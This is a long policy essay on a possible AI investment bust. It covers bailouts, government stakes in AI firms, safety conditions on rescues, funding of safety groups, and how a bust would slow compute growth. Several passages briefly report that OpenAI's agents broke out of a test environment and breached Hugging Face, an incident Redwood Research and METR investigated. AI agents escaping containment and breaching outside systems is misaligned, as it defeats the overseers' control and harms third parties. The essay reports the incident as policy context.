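OpenAI asked for federal help well before anyone accused it of wanting a bailout. In March 2025 it urged the White House to offer tax credits and loans to companies building AI infrastructure. On October 27 it asked for a 35% tax credit for investment in US chip factories to be extended to data centers, AI servers and electrical grid parts, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025).

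If half of the roughly $730 billion that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026 qualified, the credit would cost about $128 billion a year, nearly half as much as the whole CHIPS Act package. It would be a subsidy during a boom, but a covert bailout if the government granted it after a bust to keep builders solvent. The request is already written, so those seeking the credit would have a proposal ready for a crisis, just as advocates of regulation might.

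The dispute began on November 5, 2025, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested at a Wall Street Journal event that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance chips. The interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, and she replied, "Exactly."

A government guarantee would shift the risk of losses from lenders to taxpayers. Suppose a lender charges 9% interest on a $10 billion loan because the borrower might fail. If the government guarantees the loan, the lender might accept 5%, which saves the borrower $400 million a year. Taxpayers get nothing for taking on the risk unless the government charges a fee. Friar also said that a guarantee would let companies borrow more against the same equipment. That could add to the debt that makes a bust dangerous.

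Friar withdrew the remark within hours. According to ITPro, she said the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" and that American strength in technology depends on industrial capacity that companies and the government must build together. People who favor government support tend to argue similarly that the whole country will use the new factories, power lines and chips, and so should share the cost.

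The next day Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. He added that "taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025). Sacks, who was still at the White House, promised that there would be no federal bailout of AI. He argued that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. By November 7 unnamed officials were telling reporters that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

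Warren did not accept these assurances. In a November 18 letter to Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, she suggested that OpenAI might be tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that officials would have to rescue it (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). Two months later she told Altman that he had ruled out guarantees for OpenAI but not for the industry as a whole. OpenAI would gain a great deal from industry-wide help. By then, Sacks had still not answered her letter.

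Later in November Sacks wrote that a reversal of AI investment would risk a recession and that "we can't afford to go backwards". Many readers took this as support for a bailout. He was "puzzled" by this reading, according to Asianet Newsable, and said he opposed a bailout and didn't think the industry needed one.

The two positions are compatible because someone can refuse to save OpenAI and still want to do a lot to keep money flowing into AI. Loosening rules is one way to do that without a conventional bailout. Sacks's argument about replacements also applies best when only one company fails. If investors abandoned several developers at once, the survivors might be too weak to replace them.

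Reed Albergotti, Semafor's technology editor, thought the alarm was misplaced. In *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025), he argued that technology has no equivalent of a bank that is too big to fail, and that failure is normal in Silicon Valley. This was true of startups that ran on investors' money, but it is less reassuring about data centers built with loans from funds that invest for insurers and pensions.

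### Government stakes and a public wealth fund

By 2026 the discussion had moved from guarantees to shares. In April OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in frontier developers and in companies that use AI, and could pay its returns to American households. In June the news site NOTUS reported that federal officials were discussing a related idea, in which AI companies would donate shares to the government. Altman had raised it with Trump more than a year earlier. Deutscher (2026) described both plans in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* and noted that officials had not decided how large the stakes would be.

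Trump confirmed the talks, saying the public could become "a partner with the companies" and predicting that Americans would like AI better as a result. In July OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was staying out.

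Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would give the public half ownership of the large AI companies, and he said it would let the government block decisions that could harm Americans. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, told conservatives that a government-owned AI could watch citizens, rewrite history and make benefits depend on approved behavior. He said nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already under way. He also blamed AI executives for the bill's popularity, because they had spent years describing the technology's dangers (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*).

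None of these plans, as described in June and July, was a bailout, because the companies would be giving something to the government and were not about to fail. But the plans would affect what happens in a bust, because a government that owns shares loses money when their price falls. If households also received a yearly payment from AI profits, they might blame regulation for a smaller check. Remmelt's campaign counts on public anger at the industry, which Trump hoped shared ownership would reduce.

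The payment would be small at first. If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the government owned 5%, and the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, the total would be $2 billion, or about $15 for each of some 130 million households. OpenAI is losing money, so even this would have to come from selling shares. A 50% stake would pay ten times as much, and voters might then start to care about the share price.

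### The campaign against a rescue

Several groups are trying to rule out a bailout before anyone formally asks for one. Matthew Sherer of the Open Markets Institute argues that the boom increasingly looks like a dangerous speculative bubble, and that policymakers should prepare now to resist large technology companies' demands for help. Ramzanali also opposes a bailout, but suggests that if the government does help companies, it should get something of comparable value for the public, such as shares.

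Jeff Hauser and Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on the executive branch, reject even that exchange. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026), published in the left-wing magazine the American Prospect, they argue that the 2008 bank rescue hurt Democrats at the polls. They add that the crypto industry spent record sums to elect Trump after the Biden administration had protected depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, and they expect AI executives to be no more grateful. In their view, taking shares in return for a rescue would make the public part owner of an industry they consider "sketchy to its core".

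They would let the companies go bankrupt. Bankruptcy wipes out shareholders, but the data centers and the technology still exist, and the country could decide what to do with them without the current founders in charge. Block explains that under Chapter 11 of US bankruptcy law, a company usually keeps operating while it negotiates with its creditors. Creditors can't collect their debts in the meantime, and for 120 days only the company can propose a plan.

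This is a good answer to the claim that only a bailout can save the technology, but it is less satisfactory on safety. Creditors want their money back, so they would tend to favor the highest bidder for a developer's models, whatever that bidder's safety record. The bankrupt company might also have laid off the staff who tested the models. Anyone who supports bankruptcy for frontier developers should want advance rules on who may buy a dangerous model and who guards it until the sale.

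The usual economic objection to bailouts, moral hazard, also applies. Investors who expect the government to cover their losses will take bigger risks. The Minneapolis Fed has described a possible remedy that the economist Javier Bianchi studied using a model of financial crises. In the best version, the government rescues firms but also taxes their debt so that they borrow less. A less ambitious version has no such tax, but the government helps only when the whole financial system is in distress, and it treats all institutions alike. A guarantee for OpenAI alone would not meet the conditions of either version.

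Some conservatives also object to rescue. A column in The Blaze attacked tax exemptions for data centers and asked why their owners should get faster relief from environmental rules than the power plants that supply the centers. In November 2026 the New American, a far-right magazine, argued that government stakes would concentrate more power in Washington (Kyrylenko, 2026, *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*). Opposition on both sides would make it hard for members of Congress to vote for a large cash bailout.

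The Revolving Door Project renewed its campaign on November 20, asking Democrats to reject the use of public funds to rescue the industry "under any circumstance" (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026, *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*). Such a pledge would not stop a legislature from postponing safety audits. It might make that more likely, because lawmakers who can't offer money will look for something else to offer. People who care about frontier AI should therefore want any such pledge to cover safety rules too. Block's preference for open help points to an awkward trade-off between public money and safety. If a government is determined to help a developer, a loan that leaves safety rules in place could be safer than an exemption that costs taxpayers nothing.

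### Could a rescue carry safety conditions?

A lender can demand a lot before it lends. Chrysler had to find at least $1.43 billion in concessions and other help from its banks, workers, suppliers and others. It also had to send regular reports to a federal board, which could demand immediate repayment if the company broke its conditions. The government received the right to buy Chrysler shares at $13 each, and sold that right for a profit of $311.1 million when the company recovered.

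In principle, the government could lend to an AI developer on the condition that it accept independent audits, keep its models under strong security and pause training if tests found a serious danger. The government would do best to pay in installments, each after a successful audit. Once a developer has all the money, a threat to demand it back becomes less believable, because carrying it out could cause the failure that the loan was meant to prevent.

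A loan agreement would bind only the companies that needed the loan. OpenAI might accept audits to survive, while Google, which has its own cash, might accept no conditions. Officials in a hurry would probably also negotiate over jobs and repayment first, so safety conditions would have to be ready in advance, as Ramzanali wants economic reforms to be.

The government's stake in the chipmaker Intel shows that shares offer less control than people may expect. On August 22, 2025, Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million shares, about 10% of the company, at $20.47 each, for a total of $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that Intel had already won but not yet received, including $5.7 billion under the CHIPS Act.

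The government became one of Intel's largest shareholders but gave up most of the powers that usually go with that position. It got no board seat and no special right to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. It also dropped its right to reclaim earlier grants or share in the profits from them. Any leverage it had came before the deal, when it held unpaid grants and Trump was publicly demanding that Intel's chief executive resign.

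One term did carry a real condition. The government received a five-year warrant, the right to buy about 240 million more shares at $20 each, but it can use the warrant only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its chip manufacturing business. If Intel sold that business while its shares traded at $40, the government could gain about $4.8 billion at the other shareholders' expense. Intel therefore has a strong reason to keep the factories.

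A similar warrant could protect safety by giving the government the right to buy shares cheaply if a developer released a frontier model without an independent audit. A penalty of billions would worry investors far more than the fines in New York's law. But if a bust pushed the shares below $20, the right to buy them at that price would be worthless, and the penalty would vanish just when the company was most tempted to neglect safety. Setting the purchase price at one cent would fix this.

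Someone would still have to enforce the penalty, and a government that owns shares in the company has mixed motives. Each $1 fall in Intel's share price costs the US government $433 million on paper. If it owned 5% of an AI developer worth $1 trillion, a safety rule that cut the company's value by a tenth would reduce the value of the government's stake by $5 billion. The Commerce Department holds the Intel shares, and in 2025 it also ran export controls on chips and the federal center that tests frontier AI models. If it also held OpenAI shares, it would have a financial stake in a company whose models it tests for safety.

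The government already has an interest in corporate profits because it taxes them at 21%. But it taxes OpenAI's rivals at the same rate, so it loses little if customers move from one American developer to another. It would lose more if it owned shares only in OpenAI. The conflict of interest would be worst if the government owned part of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, and then had to decide which company's model was safe to release. If it owned shares in every developer through a fund, it would have less reason to favor one of them, but more reason to regulate all of them leniently.

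Sanders's bill would give the government enough votes to overrule a company's managers, which the Intel deal does not. Officials could use those votes to delay a dangerous model or, as Sacks feared, to make a chatbot favor the party in power. It would be safer to put the shares in an independent fund and leave the testing to an agency with no financial interest in them. Regulators in California, New York and Illinois already come close to this, since their states would own no shares even if the federal government did. That separation would end if Congress replaced state AI laws with federal regulation, as the Senate draft proposes, while the federal government was also a shareholder.

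## The case against waiting for a bust

Even if no government rescued the industry, a bust could be a bad time to ask for rules on frontier AI. Lawmakers might decide that powerful AI had been hype, and the groups that warn about it might run short of money at the same time. Some states have also passed such rules without a bust.

### A bust as proof of hype

In a Vox newsletter, Piper (2024) expected that if the next models disappointed and the excitement faded, she would hear a lot of "it turns out we didn't need AI safety." She thought that conclusion would be a mistake, because people would keep trying to build AI that reasons as well as humans and much faster. But many people had come to equate AI safety with the claim that such systems were only a few years away, so if the systems didn't arrive on time, the case for AI safety would look refuted.

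In *Bubble Politics*, written after OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Anton Leicht argues that a bust could come even if the models don't disappoint, because investors have bet on incompatible futures. Some data centers will pay off only if a few countries run AI for the whole world, and others only if every country wants its own, so somebody will lose money even if AI succeeds. Those losses could frighten other investors and make politicians wary of backing AI projects, and the public would hear that the bubble had burst.

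Leicht thinks a bust would hurt AI policy experts more than the leading developers. The experts earned their reputation by predicting faster progress than others, and they often cited investment totals as evidence. Lawmakers' offices keep old memos and would compare them with the news. A crash caused by debt should discredit AGI less than one caused by disappointing models, the kind Remmelt had in mind, but Leicht's argument suggests that few lawmakers would notice the difference.

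After a bust, plenty of people would be ready to argue that the danger was never real. McNamee (2026), in *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype*, denies that rogue technology will kill anyone and calls the threat to financial stability the real danger. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes talk of existential risk as an ideological distraction that the investment bubble has inflated. A December 2025 post, *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, expressed hope that a burst would lead effective altruists, who try to find the most useful ways to do good, to rethink their belief that AGI is close. It argued partly that generative AI was of little practical use to businesses. That claim looks weak now that OpenAI and Anthropic take in $27 billion a quarter, but a bust would make it persuasive again.

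There has been one small test of whether frontier AI bills can survive a dip in enthusiasm for AI. GPT-5 disappointed many people, and Leicht reported that policymakers were asking whether it was a flop. MIT Technology Review later ran a package of stories called "Hype Correction," for which, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, prominent researchers explained why they were still worried. During those same months, the governors of California and New York signed their frontier AI laws. The dip did not kill either bill, but both were already far along and nobody had lost their retirement savings.

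Events also matter more now than they did in 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed test environment and breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A warning based on that breach does not depend on a forecast, so it would still be true if Nvidia's shares fell. A bust would most damage the credibility of advocates who have staked their reputations on a date for AGI.

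The usual reply is that lawmakers can restrict a weakened industry for other reasons, and Leicht would agree that they might. He expects a correction to help environmentalists, copyright advocates and organized labor, which is roughly the coalition Remmelt wants. But he considers this dangerous, because populist politicians could use the bust to dismiss serious claims about AI along with the silly ones. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse* shows how that could happen. It urges policymakers to reject automation hype and treats the bubble as the true risk to jobs. A legislator who accepted this would have good reason to regulate lenders and employers, but hardly any to require tests for catastrophic risks.

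Leicht advises people who have made bold claims about AI to "do nothing" after a burst, stay out of sight for a while, and return when public discussion of AI resumes. This may protect their reputations, but policy windows are short, and other people will write the law if frontier AI experts are absent during one.

### Who pays for AI safety work

The groups that would have to act during the window depend heavily on technology fortunes. Their largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. According to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

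One of its grantees is Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might misbehave. After the Hugging Face breach, Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reported that Redwood's money came from a Coefficient grant of $36,566,000. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that this kind of safety infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support."

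Much more money may come from Anthropic. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. In *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Pollard (2026) valued this pledge at $112 billion at the initial offering price. When Anthropic's 5,300 employees donate shares, the company also donates shares of its own. A fall in the share price would reduce the value of both the donated shares and the company's match.

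| Source of money | Size | Main wealth behind it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $2 billion in 2026, about half of it for global health charities | Facebook fortune | Smith; The Next Web |
| OpenAI Foundation | At least $1 billion planned for 2026 | Stake in OpenAI | The Next Web |
| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion pledged, with no timetable | Anthropic shares | Pollard |
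| Anthropic's staff | Unknown | Anthropic shares | Pollard |

Only part of this will go to AI safety. Malaria nets and animal welfare are also popular with these donors.

A correction is enough to do damage, even if investment in AI keeps growing. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, 2026 and were trading at $82.78 five days later (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). At the opening price, the founders' pledge would have been worth about $150 billion. In less than a week it lost nearly $39 billion on paper, about 19 times what Coefficient expects to give in 2026, even though Anthropic did not have to cancel any data centers. A correction could therefore hurt the industry's critics before it hurt Google's or Amazon's lobbying.

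The damage would take a while to reach charities' budgets, because they could keep spending grants they had already received. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, charities had to return some of its founder's donations because he had committed fraud. Jeff Kaufman, who works at a biosecurity nonprofit, does not expect this to happen with donations from Anthropic's donors, who earned their shares honestly, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* in Transformer, an AI publication funded mainly by Coefficient. New grants are less secure. A general fall in technology shares would probably affect Coefficient within a grant cycle or two, since Meta is itself one of the biggest spenders on AI.

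Donations from Anthropic employees are exposed to a bust right now because most of the money is still in company shares. Pollard reports that many employees can't sell or donate the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. Under the company's prospectus, shares become available to sell in batches, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026): up to 303 million on December 15, the same number on January 5, 353 million on each of two later dates, and another 1.7 billion after the annual results. A steep fall in the share price this winter would shrink the donations before most staff could make them.

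Today's safety groups would probably survive a market fall in 2027, but they would not grow as planned, and any that had already hired in expectation of the windfall would be in trouble. The Next Web warns that the budget for auditing AI would shrink just as the case for audits got stronger. That is not quite true yet, because money made from Facebook still funds most safety work, but it will become truer each year as money from Anthropic's shareholders replaces that funding.

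Some groups have avoided industry money. METR, for example, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Illinois will also require audits by law, and if developers pay for them, as companies usually do, that work will no longer depend on donations.

### Laws passed during the boom

California, New York and Illinois all adopted their frontier AI laws while investment was rising, so such laws can pass without a bust.

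California enacted SB 53 mainly because one legislator was stubborn. In 2024, state senator Scott Wiener got an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, through the legislature. It would have made developers take precautions against catastrophic harm and let the state sue them if they failed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but promised to keep working on the subject, and he asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, stressed transparency. Wiener rewrote SB 53 along those lines, Anthropic endorsed it, and Newsom signed it that September. The law passed without a disaster because Wiener came back with a milder bill and Newsom had already said he wanted one.

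New York's law also had determined sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's. By then she could cite California as a large state that had already acted. Illinois went further in July 2026 by adding audits. The Hugging Face breach happened the same month, probably too late to explain the legislators' votes, because they normally finish their session by the end of May.

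Elections may have helped keep attention on frontier AI. Wiener and Bores both went on to run for Congress, and the issue gave them something to be known for and brought in donations. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a political group that backed Bores, and the publication Transformer counted $401,250 in donations from the company's employees to Bores, Wiener and two other candidates. A fall in Anthropic's share price could also reduce these donations.

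Remmelt can fairly answer that the new state laws fall far short of the premarket approval he wants, and that the stricter California bill failed. The laws that passed prove that modest rules can pass without a bust, but not that strong ones can.

Passing AI legislation is harder in Washington. Democrats controlled the governor's office and both legislative chambers in all three states, so a few persistent sponsors could get a bill to a governor who might sign it. In the US Senate, most bills need 60 of 100 votes, and the White House has been deregulating. Still, in July 2025, in the middle of the boom, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The vote suggests that members of both parties will defy the industry when they only have to block a measure, but passing a new law takes much more agreement.

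An incident looks like the most likely opening for federal action. In 2020 hackers got into US government networks through software made by SolarWinds. Two years later, for reasons unrelated to share prices, Congress passed a law that makes operators of critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents. The states now require something close to this of frontier developers. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, by gabsherm, explains that the law drew heavily on more than 80 recommendations that a federal commission had published nine months before the hack became public.

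AI has had its incident, the Hugging Face breach, and two months later Senate negotiators had a draft on blocking unsafe models. But AI may lack the trusted insiders that cybersecurity had. gabsherm notes that the administration narrowed the mission of the federal AI Safety Institute, and that a federal board for reviewing major cyber incidents was dissolved during an investigation.

### Pressing now and preparing for later

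Advocates can push for rules now and still prepare for a bust, and most of the work is the same. gabsherm recommends proposals that are short enough to anchor a negotiation and that congressional staff have already seen from people they trust. An audit bill written for next year's session would also be useful in a crisis, when others will have their own drafts. The 2008 bank rescue grew out of a three-page Treasury proposal written months before the crisis hit.

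Preparing for a bust competes for money with campaigning before one. Lewars (2026), who advises large donors, argues in *Most donors get risk wrong* that people with AI shares should sell some now, because a crash would hit most of effective altruism's funding at once and make each remaining dollar worth more. Suppose a donor with $10 million in Anthropic shares sells half. If the price then falls 60%, the donor has $7 million instead of $4 million; if it doubles, $15 million instead of $20 million. That is cheap insurance for a movement that expects to need cash in a bust. But money held back for a bust cannot pay for a campaign in 2027, and many Anthropic employees don't want to sell anyway. When they could sell in April, buyers could not get as many shares as they wanted.

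Waiting for a bust also requires different allies from acting now. Anthropic's endorsement helped SB 53, and its employees may soon fund much of the field. A group that plans to push for regulation when AI companies are weak can't count on Anthropic's support or its employees' money. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Groups like hers would lose little in a crash, but they also have the least money to prepare for one.

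Advocates of AI regulation would face their hardest choice if Congress offered a modest federal law that overrode state laws. If they expect a bust to make much tougher rules possible, they should reject the offer and keep the state laws in the meantime. But if they expect to be ridiculed and short of money after a bust, they should negotiate the best terms they can get now, while policymakers still listen to their warnings.

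## Would a bust slow the development of frontier AI?

A bust would probably slow frontier AI development, though by less than one might expect from the fall in spending. A correction that did not reduce spending would hardly slow it at all, as the fall in Chinese AI shares suggests. Anyone who waits for a bust is partly counting on such a slowdown. Remmelt expected developers to cancel training runs when money ran short, which would give regulators a chance to catch up.

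### From money to capability

A model's capability depends largely on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the training methods use that power. Researchers multiply the two to get effective compute. A method that reaches the same result with a third of the computing power triples effective compute, just as three times as many chips would. Anthropic has called such methods "compute multipliers," according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

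The computing power a developer can use depends in turn on its budget and on what a dollar buys. So, for each year:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in computing power per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

Suppose, for illustration, that each year a leading developer spends 2.5 times as much, a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Effective compute then grows 10.5-fold a year (2.5 × 1.4 × 3), and a 1,000-fold gain takes about 2.9 years. If a bust freezes spending, growth drops to 4.2-fold a year (1.4 × 3), and the same gain takes about 4.8 years. If algorithms also become only twice as efficient each year, growth drops to 2.8-fold and the gain takes about 6.7 years.

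Recent estimates are close to these numbers, though a little lower for the industry as a whole. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of algorithmic progress, all between about 3 and 4 times a year. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the cost of leading AI supercomputers doubled every 13 months and their performance every nine. This implies that spending on them grew about 1.9 times a year and performance per dollar about 1.3 times a year. Epoch AI also finds that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. The 2.5 figure includes both higher spending and cheaper computing, and is close to the product of the two supercomputer rates (1.9 × 1.3). A leading developer can grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

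| Time to a 1,000-fold gain (illustrative) | Leading developer (2.5 × 1.4 × 3) | Whole industry (1.9 × 1.3 × 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps growing | 2.9 years | 3.4 years |
| Spending stays flat | 4.8 years | 5.1 years |
| Spending stays flat and algorithms improve only 2 times a year | 6.7 years | 7.2 years |

In both columns, flat spending delays the gain by a little under two years, and slower algorithmic progress at least doubles that delay. In a real bust, spending would also fall before leveling off. If the leading developer's budget fell by half and then stayed flat, the delay would grow by about six months.

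A bust could easily slow algorithmic progress too, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. They train models with and without a new method and compare the results. A developer that cuts its computing budget can run fewer of these tests.

Some methods also show their full benefit only in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a hypothetical design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the usual one in a small training run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Nobody would get the larger benefit if nobody could afford the larger run. Davidson guesses that this would slow AI-driven progress only slightly, but that guess depends on how AI companies measure their own gains, which they have not published.

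An experiment with small models gives some idea of what research can achieve on a tight budget. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models using the methods and data publicly available in each year from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains multiplied efficiency by about 1.9 each year, close to the slower rate in the table. Patel and Han think the designs mattered mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, a benefit that would be less useful in a bust. Finding better data would still make training more efficient, at least for small models.

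### A study of slower computing growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines what would happen to AI progress if computing power grew more slowly. It measures progress by METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

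Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the computing power used in training, and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. E is the computing power used in experiments, λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. In the long run, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If E stops growing, researchers use up the easy ideas and algorithmic progress slows toward zero.

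Time horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. For the equations to fit that record, a given percentage increase in effective compute must always produce the same percentage increase in the time horizon. The two growth rates are therefore proportional, so if growth in computing power halves, growth in the time horizon does too.

To test this, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models within each family differ in size but use almost the same methods. On a logarithmic chart, the time horizon should rise in a straight line with training compute, with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for how much data each model had for its size. Whitfill and colleagues did not consider the test decisive because the line flattened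 a little at the top and the test covered only two families.

They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that can complete month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that can complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the old trend implied. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to come after the slowdown starts. If the flattening at the top of the trend line is real, the delays are longer, at seven years instead of two for week-long tasks.

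OpenAI's projections have risen since then, so those dates are outdated, but the proportional rule can still be applied to a bust. In the leading developer's example, a spending freeze reduces growth in computing power from 3.5 times a year to 1.4 times, about a quarter of the old rate in logarithmic terms. A time horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every 26 months. This is a much bigger slowdown than the table shows, because in this model algorithmic progress slows as much as growth in computing power does.

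The model probably overstates the effect because it includes experimental computing as the only input to research. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving the growth in computing power slowed growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. More seriously, the model omits AI that does research itself, as they acknowledge. Working backward from the same data, they estimated that algorithms improve by a factor of 3.5 a year, with a confidence interval of about 2 to 37, so the 3 in the table is far from certain.

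Progress has also sped up. According to *METR Time Horizons*, recent models' time horizons double about every 3.5 months, which means they grow roughly tenfold a year, up from 3.3-fold. If a slowdown in computing halved the rate of doubling, time horizons would go back to doubling every seven months, a pace people already found alarming. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of four measures of capability and linked it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A new training method can evidently speed up progress even when the supply of chips grows no faster.

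In its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on computing to slow the growth of time horizons only "somewhat," because companies would put more money into algorithms. That is plausible if chips or electricity run short, but in a bust developers would have less money to put into algorithms.

### What a bust would leave standing

A bust would not switch off the many AI chips the world already has. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported that their total capacity in January 2026 exceeded that of 15 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick.

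Total computing capacity would keep growing through the first year of quite a severe bust, but much more slowly. Suppose the chips sold each year have 2.5 times the capacity of those sold the year before, and none wear out. The latest year's chips then make up 60% of total capacity. If the capacity sold falls by half the next year, the total still rises by 30%, compared with 150% if the boom continues.

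Developers might also get computing power cheaply. Data centers need years of rent to pay for themselves, so if several developers cut back at once, owners with empty buildings would have to lower their prices. If rents halved, a developer with an unchanged budget could double its computing power, which is about what six or seven months of growth would have given it during the boom. If its budget also halved, it could rent only as much as before. Cheap chips would speed up AI development most if they went to researchers with new ideas and little money, which is why Remmelt worried about them.

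There was no glut in 2026, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought computing prices might even be rising. If a bust did create surplus chips, they would be spread across many sites, which would make them less useful for the largest training runs than the same number of chips at one site. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest single data center had doubled every seven months since August 2024, and noted that larger sites make it easier to train more capable models. That growth depends on new construction, so it would probably be among the first things to stall. Developers with long contracts would keep paying the old prices. Anthropic can't cancel about half of its commitments, so it would still have plenty of computing power but would benefit little from a fall in rents.

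Some frontier developers also belong to companies that can pay for research out of other profits. Google, for example, can train its next model even if outside investors lose faith in AI. But it has less cash to spare than it used to. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the hyperscalers' combined capital spending was on course in June 2026 to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter, so they would struggle to keep building at that rate in a bust.

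AI developers could stop building data centers and still train new models. In one check, Whitfill and colleagues assumed that training accounts for only a tenth of a developer's research computing. A rich company could easily protect its most important training run by cutting back elsewhere. If it cut experiments, though, the next model would come out on time but the one after that would be set back.

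A slowdown would probably lag well behind the crash that caused it, because models released in the first year would mostly come from chips and research that developers had paid for during the boom. Lawmakers who acted soon after a crash would therefore be regulating an industry that was still improving its products. Continued progress might make warnings about frontier AI easier to believe, but advocates could not count on extra time to make their case.

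### AI that does AI research

In the autumn of 2026, evidence emerged that AI was speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports on an 11-week investigation with unusual access to the company's data and staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes its main estimates. Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-defined tasks. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

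If that is right, spending matters less than it used to. In the leading developer's example, twice the pace means effective compute grows 110-fold a year (10.5 × 10.5). If spending and chip prices follow their earlier path, all the extra growth must come from better algorithms, and a 1,000-fold gain takes about a year and a half. Freezing spending would add only about four months to that time, provided algorithms kept improving just as fast.

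But the estimate is shaky. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it.

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Karthik Tadepalli argues that some of the acceleration attributed to AI came from more research compute. He reasons that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in research compute as a whole. Once Tadepalli allows for more research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to less than half.

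The model he uses makes software progress proportional to labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45, where labor includes work done by AI. If a bust halved research compute and nothing else changed, software progress would slow by about 27%. To make up for that, AI would have to increase total labor by about 76%. This may be possible, since Cotra estimates that AI already multiplies the work of Anthropic's researchers by about ten. But AI workers also run on chips, so a developer short of compute would have to choose between running more AI workers and running more experiments.

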